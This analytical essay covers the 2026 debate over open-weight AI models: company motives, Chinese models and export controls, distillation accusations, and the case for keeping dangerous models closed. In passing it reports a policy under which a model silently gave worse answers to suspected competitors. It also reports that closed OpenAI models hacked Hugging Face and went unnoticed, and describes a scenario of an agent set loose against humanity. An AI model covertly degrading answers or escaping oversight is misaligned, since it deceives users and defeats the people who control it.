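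Misha Laskin, chief executive of the American startup Reflection AI, told the GTC conference in March that models are "fundamental knowledge infrastructure" and that such infrastructure "yearns for openness". This is more a slogan than an argument, since electricity grids are also infrastructure and a single company often runs one. His forecast that open models will match the strong closed ones within a couple of years matters more, because without rough parity, open weights can't do much to limit the leading developer's power.

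Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX signed the letter after its launch, replied to Huang's post with "This has my full support. Jensen is right." He gave no reason of his own. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he was "glad to see" the support for open weights, and SmarterX reports that he wants the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). These statements support access and American success, but a company could agree with all of them and still keep its best model closed.

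### Konwinski on who decides

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, raises the concern closest to Zuckerberg's. In his summer 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but argues that, in the name of safety, a handful of companies are coming to decide who may work on the most advanced AI and what research they may do.

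Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could silently give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". His objection would apply even if Anthropic had chosen well, just as Zuckerberg's would apply even if a superintelligence had good intentions.

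The two men differ on the remedy. Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He explicitly rejects "openness at all costs". He concedes that the commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest labs, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. Such a commons could expose a powerful lab's mistakes, but it would need a government or a rival of similar strength to restrain a lab that ignored the criticism.

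### What the companies sell

| Speaker | What the company sells | How open weights help it | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nvidia | AI chips | More organisations run models and need chips | Against monopoly |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Cloud computing and business software | Cheap, interchangeable models raise demand for the cloud | Against monopoly, for customers' independence |
| Karp, Palantir | Software that connects models to a customer's data | It can offer a model its customers control without training one | For independence |
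| Mensch, Mistral | Premium closed models, subscriptions, European computing power | Free models attract customers for the rest | For European independence |
| Delangue, Hugging Face | Hosting and tools for published models | More models and users come to its site | For independence |
| Laskin, Reflection AI | Services around its own open models | Openness sets it apart from the closed labs | Against monopoly |
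| Altman and Brockman, OpenAI | Access to closed models | Little directly, but a ban would extend government control over releases | For access and American success |
| Musk, SpaceX | Rockets, satellite internet, the Grok chatbot | Unclear | Endorses Huang |
| Konwinski, Databricks and Perplexity | Data software and AI search | They can build on models that others trained | Against rule by a few labs |

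Some of the speakers openly acknowledge their commercial interest. "Free AI should be great for chips," Huang told Axios, and Karp said on CNBC that he was profiting from his customers' distrust of the labs. Forlini writes that she isn't "buying what any of these guys are saying". She adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's big customers, are trying to depend less on its chips, so users of open models could become its main market.

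Her suspicion of their motives is reasonable, but they may still be right. A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. Huang has a reason to praise open models whether or not they spread power, so his praise is almost no evidence either way. It also doesn't change the strength of the other evidence, such as Coinbase's bills or the models that disappeared in June.

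An interest in the outcome isn't enough to refute a claim, because both sides have one and they can't both be wrong about whether restricting open models is a mistake. Companies that sell closed models stand to gain if Washington restricts cheaper rivals. Huang hinted at this in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), where he said that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". Interconnects' *Kimi K3* adds that many people who shape the discussion have an incentive to play down how good open models are.

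A speaker's interest is more useful as a guide to what they may have left out. Sofi checks Nadella's argument this way by asking who gains when companies can easily swap one AI model for another. Model makers lose their power to charge high prices, and customers have more to spend on the cloud services that run the models. Microsoft did something similar when it licensed its operating system, MS-DOS, to every PC maker that wanted it. Competition among the makers drove down PC prices, while Microsoft kept the profitable part of the business, the operating system.

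Sofi still thinks Nadella's advice is worth taking, because a company that can change models is less exposed to a lab's price rises. But Nadella doesn't mention how hard it is to leave a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 63 percent of the cloud market, and a business that builds its data and tools around one provider may have to rebuild them to move. Sofi wants to make clouds easier to leave as well, partly through regulation.

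Palantir's advice to avoid depending on outside suppliers applies equally to Palantir itself. The Next Web notes that France's foreign intelligence service has already replaced the company with a French rival.

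## How Chinese AI leaders present open models as a check on US dominance

Chinese executives who release open models talk mostly about recruits, reputation and users. They say less about American dominance than one might expect, and leave the talk of monopoly to their government. Journalists, however, often describe the models as a way around the world's dependence on American suppliers, which seems an obvious use for them from China's perspective.

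### Liang Wenfeng on moats and following

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund. In July 2024, about half a year before DeepSeek's R1 made him famous, he gave his fullest account of open models in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked what would stop rivals from copying the design DeepSeek had just published, Liang answered that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI could not keep others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's real protection was a team that knew how to produce the next idea.

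Liang's claim that closed models hold only a temporary lead explains why DeepSeek loses little by publishing. It also somewhat weakens the argument that open models are a check on power, because open weights would then only end that lead sooner. Liang qualified the claim later in the interview, saying that there were no secrets in technology but that copying takes time and money, which is why Nvidia's lead in chips remains wide.

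Liang's other reasons were that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work and that open source, which he called "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", earns a company respect. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters article carried by Fidelity, translates the last part as "soft power". Liang was talking about what a company gains, not about foreign policy.

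He spoke about the United States mainly with admiration. He credited generations of Western-led technical communities with the progress that Chinese firms had relied on, and said China should become a contributor instead of a free rider. He said Chinese AI couldn't follow forever, and that the gap that mattered was between originality and imitation. His one complaint about American power was practical. He said DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but bans on shipments of advanced chips. He wanted China to reach the frontier, which is a different aim from preventing anyone from controlling it.

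Two years later, minutes leaked from a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he seemed to assume that future AI systems would be open. He expected America to keep its lead in capability for now and China to become the world's "token factory" (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). China would drive down the price of intelligence as it had the price of manufactured goods.

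That would limit what American companies can charge. It would do much less to address Zuckerberg's fear that someone will use superior AI to rule everyone else, because Liang himself expects the most capable models to remain American. No one discussed the dangers of very advanced AI at the meeting.

### Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Baidu

Alibaba's leaders focus on adoption. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that he wanted its Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era. Android is free to phone makers and has made Google very powerful, so Wu seems to want Qwen to be the platform that everyone builds on. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has argued that the winner of the AI race will be whoever puts AI to use fastest, not necessarily whoever has the strongest model.

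Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot, made a similar case in Beijing in March 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *Open source models are becoming the new standard* (2026), he said that hardware makers often have to prove their improvements on open models such as his company's Kimi K2.5. This is slightly closer to an argument about power, because a company whose model is the standard test has some influence over the firms that must pass it. China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reports an interview that week in which he described Chinese firms as increasingly driving structural change in AI. But when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the reasons it gave were speeding up the spread of advanced AI and promoting research, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

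At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), warned people excited by Chinese open models that the gap with America might be widening. He said most of the big American models were closed, so doing well among open models was little evidence that China was catching up.

Robin Li of Baidu first argued against open models and later embraced them, for commercial reasons both times. In 2024 he said that open models would fall further behind closed ones and that closed models were the better business. By February 2025 he was telling investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much opening its best models could help adoption, and in June the company published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 family.

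These leaders may still care about American dominance. They have American customers and want to buy American chips, which gives them a reason not to criticize the US publicly. But their statements are much stronger evidence that open weights benefit a company trying to catch up than that such companies publish to spread power, or would keep publishing if they took the lead.

### The government's version

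The Chinese government makes the political argument openly. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang promised to "actively promote" open-source AI and share advances with other countries, especially developing ones. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* also reports his warning that "technological monopolies" would leave AI to a few countries and companies. This resembles Zuckerberg's argument, except that Li also mentions countries.

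President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He wanted to help the Global South, meaning mostly poorer countries, close its gap in AI. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) reads the emphasis on open source as part of Beijing's case for its own vision of global governance.

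Xi's specific promises are more modest than the language around them. They include 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These may be useful, but none commits any Chinese company to publishing a model.

Company leaders and the state agree that China should contribute to AI instead of just using it, and both favor the word "open". ChinaTalk notes that Liang used phrases such as "historic mission" when he discussed China's lack of chips with investors. The executives say much less about developing countries or global governance.

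Xi and Zuckerberg differ more over who should have power. Xi wants it spread among states, with AI "secure and controllable" within them, while Zuckerberg wants individuals to have AI strong enough to check businesses and governments, including their own. A Chinese open model might help someone in Kenya do without an American company, which suits Beijing. It could also help someone in China act without the state's approval, and nothing in Xi's speech suggests he would welcome that.

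### Kimi K3 and other people's computers

Chinese companies have a practical reason to publish weights, whatever their leaders believe. A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to answer every customer's questions, but US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy.

Moonshot ran into this limit within days of unveiling Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.7 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers. A company without enough computing capacity can either turn customers away or let others run its model for them.

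Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. Willison (2026) found seven providers already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A host outside China can buy chips that Moonshot can't, and its customers can use K3 without adding to the load on Moonshot's machines. So export controls meant to hold back Chinese AI also give Chinese companies a reason to publish their models' weights.

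But this only gets around the shortage of chips for running a model. The developer must still train its next model on machines it has access to, and China has fewer good chips. Liang estimated in 2024 that Chinese labs needed about twice the computing power of the best foreign labs because their model design and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. By that estimate, they needed about four times the computing power for the same result.

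Some Chinese companies have trained models in data centres abroad, where they could use Nvidia chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for much of this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

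Chinese chips might eventually remove the constraint. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors to DeepSeek, and Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on them. But he also said his larger rivals needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips". For now, much of the Chinese alternative to American AI seems to need American hardware.

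### The distillation accusation

It may also need American models. On 22 July Kratsios, the White House science official, said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his claim that Moonshot built an internal platform for this, which switched quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

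China's commerce ministry denied the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Both statements can be true, though the second sounds like a fallback in case people don't believe the first.

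The Decoder mentions indirect evidence that K3 may have learned from another model's answers. K3 did far worse than the leading models in a British test of cyber abilities and was also behind in mathematics, which could mean it picked up some skills better than others. This evidence is weak, since any developer short of computing power might put coding first and neglect the rest. Kratsios's claim is much more specific, but he didn't publish the information behind it.

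The better evidence concerns Zhipu, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources says that safeguards against distillation helped delay the release, and that the new computing rule could push it into 2027. If the safeguards did contribute to the delay, Zhipu was relying on the answers of American models to train its own.

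Whether Chinese labs depend on closed American models matters more for the argument about power than whether they stole from them. If a Chinese lab needs a closed American model's answers to train its own open model, that open model can still force American companies to cut prices, and people can keep the copies they have. But the American lab can influence how good the next open model is by making its answers harder to collect, so the open model is a weak check on the American lab's power.

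On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Better design can make up for some of what a lab loses in chips and teacher models, as Liang argued in 2024.

### A check or a second centre

Even a fully independent Chinese model might only give the world two centres of power instead of one. Two are still better for most customers. An Indonesian bank that can use either American or Chinese models loses access to AI only if both suppliers fail it, and the two governments seldom agree on whom to punish. Open weights improve the bank's position further, because neither government can take back a copy it already has. But they don't guarantee the bank a steady supply of new models, over which the Chinese developers and their government keep a good deal of control.

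Under Moonshot's licence, a business that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison credits the company for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that several developers now use such clauses to collect a share of what companies earn from hosting their models.

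Most of the seven providers on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Perhaps it was too early for them to undercut one another. But if every large host must pay Moonshot, competition among hosts can't lower the price as much as it would for a model without such terms. DeepSeek has released its models under the MIT licence since R1, which requires no payment, so a Chinese developer can give up this control if it wants to.

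Chinese content rules raise a different problem. Regulations in force since August 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. The effects of that training remain in the weights they release. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, refused to answer or gave the official line when asked about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. A country that adopted such a model for its schools would replace an American company's choices about speech with the Chinese state's.

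Open weights do offer a remedy here. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer such questions. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that to a closed Claude or GPT model. But Perplexity needed engineers and a list of topics to test, and most users will use the model unmodified. Further training will also probably leave in slants that nobody thinks to look for.

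Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed. Baidu has not released the weights of ERNIE 5.0, even though Li changed his mind about open models, and Alibaba offered its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Alibaba has since released the weights of a version of the newer Qwen3.8-Max. Like Meta, these companies open or close their models according to what suits them at the time.

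### The draft export controls of October 2026

Since 16 October 2026 it may also depend on Beijing. The commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies that day, 23 of them in AI. The catalogue would ban some exports outright and require licences for others. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the core technology of a large model would fall under the restrictions if the model meets any one of these conditions:

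- it used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of computing;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The draft's treatment of a model then depends mostly on how the model reaches people abroad. The table combines 荣's account with AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

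| What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers, through a website, app or API | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Other exports of open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| An unpublished restricted model, installed on machines abroad | Licence needed |
| Core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, or of high-performance agents for defence and core government work | Banned |

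Kimi K3 is over the size limit but exempt, because Moonshot has already published it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, is under the limit but would be restricted because of its ranking if it weren't already public too. ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit and closed, so Baidu couldn't install it in a foreign customer's data centre without permission.

The exemption reflects the fact that no one can recall published weights. In that respect the draft supports the first premise of the executives' argument, even though it comes from a government that would have good reason to recall those weights if it could. The ministry also said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, so the draft falls far short of closing the country's models to the world.

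The rest of the table is less encouraging. Beijing would let companies sell answers from a model they control, but would restrict giving foreigners control of an unpublished model. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but they would still need a licence, which the state could presumably refuse for a model it thought too valuable. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Trivium China, a research firm, described Beijing as restricting the spread of Chinese open models abroad just as Washington moved to restrict their entry into the US.

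The public consultation closed on 15 November. Companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the announcement, while they wait for the final rules.

### Dependence on China, and the case against a ban

The draft also strengthens the main American objection to Chinese open models, which is that relying on them is itself a loss of control. An American firm that runs K3 on its own servers can keep using it whatever Moonshot does, but in a year the firm will want a better model, and getting one may require a Chinese regulator's consent. A developer could also train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, and people with the weights have no reliable way to detect this.

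The US government has acted on this worry in a limited way. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It signed the order on 24 July, the day Nvidia and Microsoft published their letter, but TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the order became public only on 19 October. Agencies can ask for exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes a clause that extends the order to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

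That clause seems to combine two different risks. Typing a question into DeepSeek's own app sends it to a Chinese company, whereas using DeepSeek's weights on an American host sends DeepSeek nothing and leaves only the risk of possible faults in the model. It is reasonable for a tax office to be cautious about both, but applying the same rule to the whole economy would give up most of what open weights offer.

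China's commerce ministry called the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Four days earlier, the ministry had proposed its own controls, partly on national security grounds.

Forlini reports that in July the Trump administration was considering the much broader step of banning Chinese open models for everyone. Zuckerberg replied in his August essay that restricting foreign open models would centralise AI. Huang, who had already warned against relying on a single model, argued on X that open models "enable sovereignty". Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on an industry whose customers were spending heavily.

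Zuckerberg and Huang were probably right about the summer of 2026. Lambert calculates that without two American releases in October, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. A ban on Chinese models in July would therefore have left American businesses with closed models from a few companies or much weaker open ones. Lambert thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese open models has since roughly halved, so a ban after October would harm those businesses less.

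Amodei also opposes a ban, but the measures he prefers may do more to limit Chinese open models. In a blog post that Axios summarises, he argued that banning them would do little about the real threat, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" and compulsory safety tests for the most capable models, open or closed. The first two slow the next model's release but don't affect copies already published. By late November, Zhipu was behind schedule and Moonshot was preparing for longer gaps between releases, while anyone who had downloaded K3 could keep using it.

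## The case for keeping the most dangerous models closed

Dario Amodei published "Our position on open-weights models" on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, three days after the first version of the industry letter he had declined to sign. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and says Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open weights. He wants tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

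Few people openly ask for more than keeping the most dangerous models closed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that nobody admits to leading the campaign against open models. One exception is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. He has called for a ban on open-source models, according to The Logic's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*.

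### What a developer gives up by publishing

Amodei thinks published weights can carry more risk because safeguards are hard to apply to them, nobody can monitor their use and the developer can't withdraw them. A closed developer can train the model to refuse some requests, screen what users type and close the accounts of people who seem to be planning an attack. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic screens for hacking and biological weapons in this way. Someone who runs the weights at home faces only the model's refusals, which further training can remove. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions whose makers have deliberately removed the guardrails.

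Publishing a model's weights also makes testing harder. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that is safe in testing may not stay safe, because people can fine-tune the published version to do things it couldn't do before. The paper therefore recommends that testers try fine-tuning the model for misuse before its release. If the developer finds a flaw afterwards, it can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

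A developer that holds the only copy of a model can at least stop using it when something goes wrong. Sam Altman said OpenAI was forced to pause its own training after its closed models hacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If thousands of strangers had had copies, they could have kept using them during the pause. The incident also shows that closed models can escape their developers' control. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals for an internal evaluation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that the company took about ten days to notice the hack.

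### Why Amodei worries more about authoritarian states

Amodei ranks misuse as his second-greatest fear. His greatest is that an authoritarian state will have the world's strongest AI, which would also concentrate power. He thinks this risk depends much more on chips than on published weights. Models generally become more capable with more training compute, and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips. He concludes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

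Distillation partly gets around this limit, because learning from another model's outputs takes much less compute than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He would act against large distillation operations whether or not they lead to an open model, because he worries about the state behind the companies.

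This argument is a good reply to the view that publishing weights is enough to keep power spread, because an army could use every open model and still keep a better one for itself. But Amodei's remedy is to keep one country ahead of another, which is hard to reconcile with spreading power. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that Anthropic sells to American government and defence customers, so it can object only to the wrong states having powerful AI. The firm allows that this may be correct as American policy. Someone in Brazil might still ask who would check the United States, which the post doesn't address.

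### One test for open and closed models

Amodei says testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He says testing must be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

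The same test could affect developers of open and closed models differently. If an open model and a closed one both contain enough knowledge to help someone make a dangerous virus, the closed model's developer might pass by blocking questions about viruses. The open model's developer can't rely on a filter that users can delete, so it would have to remove the knowledge from the model or keep the weights private.

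Astral Codex Ten calls Anthropic's position ambiguous because it isn't clear what the company would want to happen if open models gain dangerous hacking abilities, which the industry expects within a year. If no open model with such abilities could pass the tests, testing might stop anyone from publishing a model near the frontier, even without a law banning open weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

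A stricter outcome for open models would be fair if they are more dangerous, and it needn't be permanent. One possible solution is to build models that are generally capable but lack the dangerous skills. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Stability AI took a simpler approach with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, removing inappropriate content from the training data for later versions after users had easily disabled the safety filter on an early one.

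The other option is to delay release until the world is better prepared. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that releasing models above a certain level of biological skill would cause many deaths in expectation, but that better screening of DNA orders would lower the risk. Seger and Dreksler likewise say only that some models will be too risky to release "at least initially".

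How long closed weights delay misuse depends on how soon other developers release similarly capable models. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to vetted defenders first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which can also build sophisticated cyberattacks. Mishcon de Reya concludes that closed weights may provide a delay but won't change the long-term outcome. That seems right for cyberattacks, though a few months is a lot of time if people use it to fix hospitals' software. A delay of a few months is much less useful in biology, where Amodei himself expects defences to take years.

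### Bengio and Hinton on open release

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 30 countries. He has no commercial model to protect, and his own research group relies on published models. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that open weights speed up research, including safety research, and help to share power. But he also said that once models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can keep them from people who want to do harm.

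In Bengio's worst case, which combines misuse with loss of control, someone who wants humanity to disappear instructs a very powerful model to pursue goals of its own that conflict with ours. Zuckerberg's plan for keeping AI systems in check assumes that each agent serves some person or business. But an owner might deliberately set an agent loose, as in Bengio's example, and with published weights it would take only one such owner.

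Bengio is just as worried about a few actors controlling AI. He described a future in which a couple of countries and a few companies make superintelligent AI safe, then use it to dominate everyone else economically, politically and militarily. He concluded that the world should treat advanced AI as a global public good, managed jointly by states and international organisations. In April 2026 he said that Mythos showed why such institutions were urgently needed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). Bengio therefore shares much of Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated control but rejects open weights as the remedy. The weakness of his alternative is that it relies on institutions that have not yet been created to manage models that already exist.

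In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told the Nobel Prize organisation that releasing the weights of large models was "crazy" (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). He feared that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design a virus like Covid, which would let one person cause "endless chaos". Elsewhere he compared open-sourcing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops.

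Hinton's comparison holds in one respect: training a frontier model, like building a nuclear weapon, takes resources that few people have. Publishing the weights gives away the result, leaving only fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. But a bomb is useful only as a weapon, whereas the same model might help a thousand doctors and one poisoner. Hinton could still be right if the one poisoner could kill millions, so his conclusion depends on how dangerous a particular model is, which is what Amodei wants to test. By October 2026, Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

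### Access to a model and a say in its governance

Supporters of open weights often say that publishing a model "democratises" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which had a co-author who worked at Google DeepMind, found that companies used the word for four different goals. The table lists these goals and what Seger and Dreksler's paper says about each.

| What people want to spread | How far publishing weights helps | Other ways to spread it |
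|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | People can adapt models to their needs, but most still need someone to build a product | Specialists run a risky model and share the results |
| Development of AI | Helps most here, within the limits of money and compute | Research access, grants of compute, training |
| Profits from AI | Developers can charge less, and others can build competing products | Taxes, or a binding promise to give away windfall profits |
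| Governance of AI | Helps least here | Citizens' assemblies, public oversight boards, law |

Access to a model lets people run and change it, but it doesn't give them a say in governance, meaning some influence over rules that also apply to other people. A nurse with a downloaded model can make it do almost anything she likes, but she has no vote on whether its developer should publish a model that could help design a virus, though that decision would affect her even if she never used AI.

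Giving people a say over AI can mean giving them less access to it, if most of them want a dangerous model kept private. They might still get most of the benefit. If a drug-discovery system is also good at finding poisons, for example, researchers could use it under tight control, and everyone could have the medicines.

This distinction exposes a gap in the executives' argument. When Meta publishes a model, a few people at Meta make an irreversible choice on everyone's behalf. Seger and Dreksler write that outsiders should perhaps have more influence over the decision to open-source a model. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter and Anthropic's refusal to publish Mythos are alike in that the company made the decision in both cases.

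Still, access can matter a great deal where governance fails. A citizens' assembly is little use to a dissident whose government ignores it, but a copy of a model might help. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models. This isn't really a reversal, since her earlier papers also counted decentralised control as a benefit.

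Seger and Dreksler's paper offers several ways to give the public a say. A lab could put major decisions to an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. It could issue a "golden share", which outvotes all the others, to a trust run by a representative committee of the public. An outside body could choose which researchers may study a closed model, so that the lab couldn't favour its friends. Some of these ideas had precedents. Meta, for example, had already held large public deliberations on difficult policy questions. A lab could decline to adopt any of these measures unless a government required it to take part.

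### Who checks the companies that keep the weights

The executives object that keeping the most dangerous models closed leaves the strongest models with a few companies. Amodei's main answer is mandatory testing, which would at least stop those companies from being the only judges of their own products. But he asks for tests before release, so a model that a lab never released, and used only to speed up its own research or serve one government, might never be tested. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) treat this private use as a serious threat to society. Zuckerberg's most dangerous scenario is also a lab keeping powerful models for itself.

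A company's legal form doesn't necessarily give the public a say either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors clearer legal grounds to put the public good ahead of shareholders. But Seger and Dreksler note that the company doesn't have to involve the public in its decisions.

Critics also say that Anthropic's position is suspiciously good for its business. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as writing that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source". The investor Bill Gurley said that open weights compete with Anthropic's commercial strategy. The Next Web adds that when the government restricted Anthropic's own models in June, the company protested that similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere, which is similar to an argument that defenders of open weights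 make.

Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. His opposition to a ban gives that claim some support, though the other measures he supports could also slow cheaper rivals. Mishcon de Reya thinks it is right to exempt smaller developers, but that labs shouldn't set the thresholds for exemption alone, because a rich lab can afford compliance more easily than a small open-source team.

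People whose interests differ from Anthropic's also make the safety argument, which is the best evidence that it is more than a sales pitch. Bengio and Hinton make it, and Thinking Machines agrees in part: it calls safe open models public goods but accepts that release is irreversible and carries real risks of misuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. None of this shows how dangerous a model must be before it should stay closed, and that is the question on which Anthropic's interests could most easily affect its judgement.

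### "Pacing the Frontier" and the bills in Congress

The day after Amodei's post, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including some at Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories worried that AI was starting to automate its own development while competition kept any one lab from slowing down.

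The request to pace frontier development applies to both open and closed models, but open weights would complicate it. Governments could probably watch a handful of labs with enormous data centres. If one of those labs had published a model close to the frontier, many more groups could continue developing it. But pacing would also give open models time to catch up, which might reduce the leaders' advantage. It would also move an important decision from companies to governments, which is closer to what Seger and Bengio want than relying on the labs' goodwill.

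Three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law by 4 December 2026, would give the government some of this power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see models the companies never release. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

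These powers seem to depend on what a model can do, not on whether its weights are public, but they would matter more for open models. If the government discovered a danger in a closed model after approving it, it could order the company to switch the model off, as it effectively did with Anthropic's models in June. With an open model, it would have to find the danger before release.

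## The case that open weights leave power where it was

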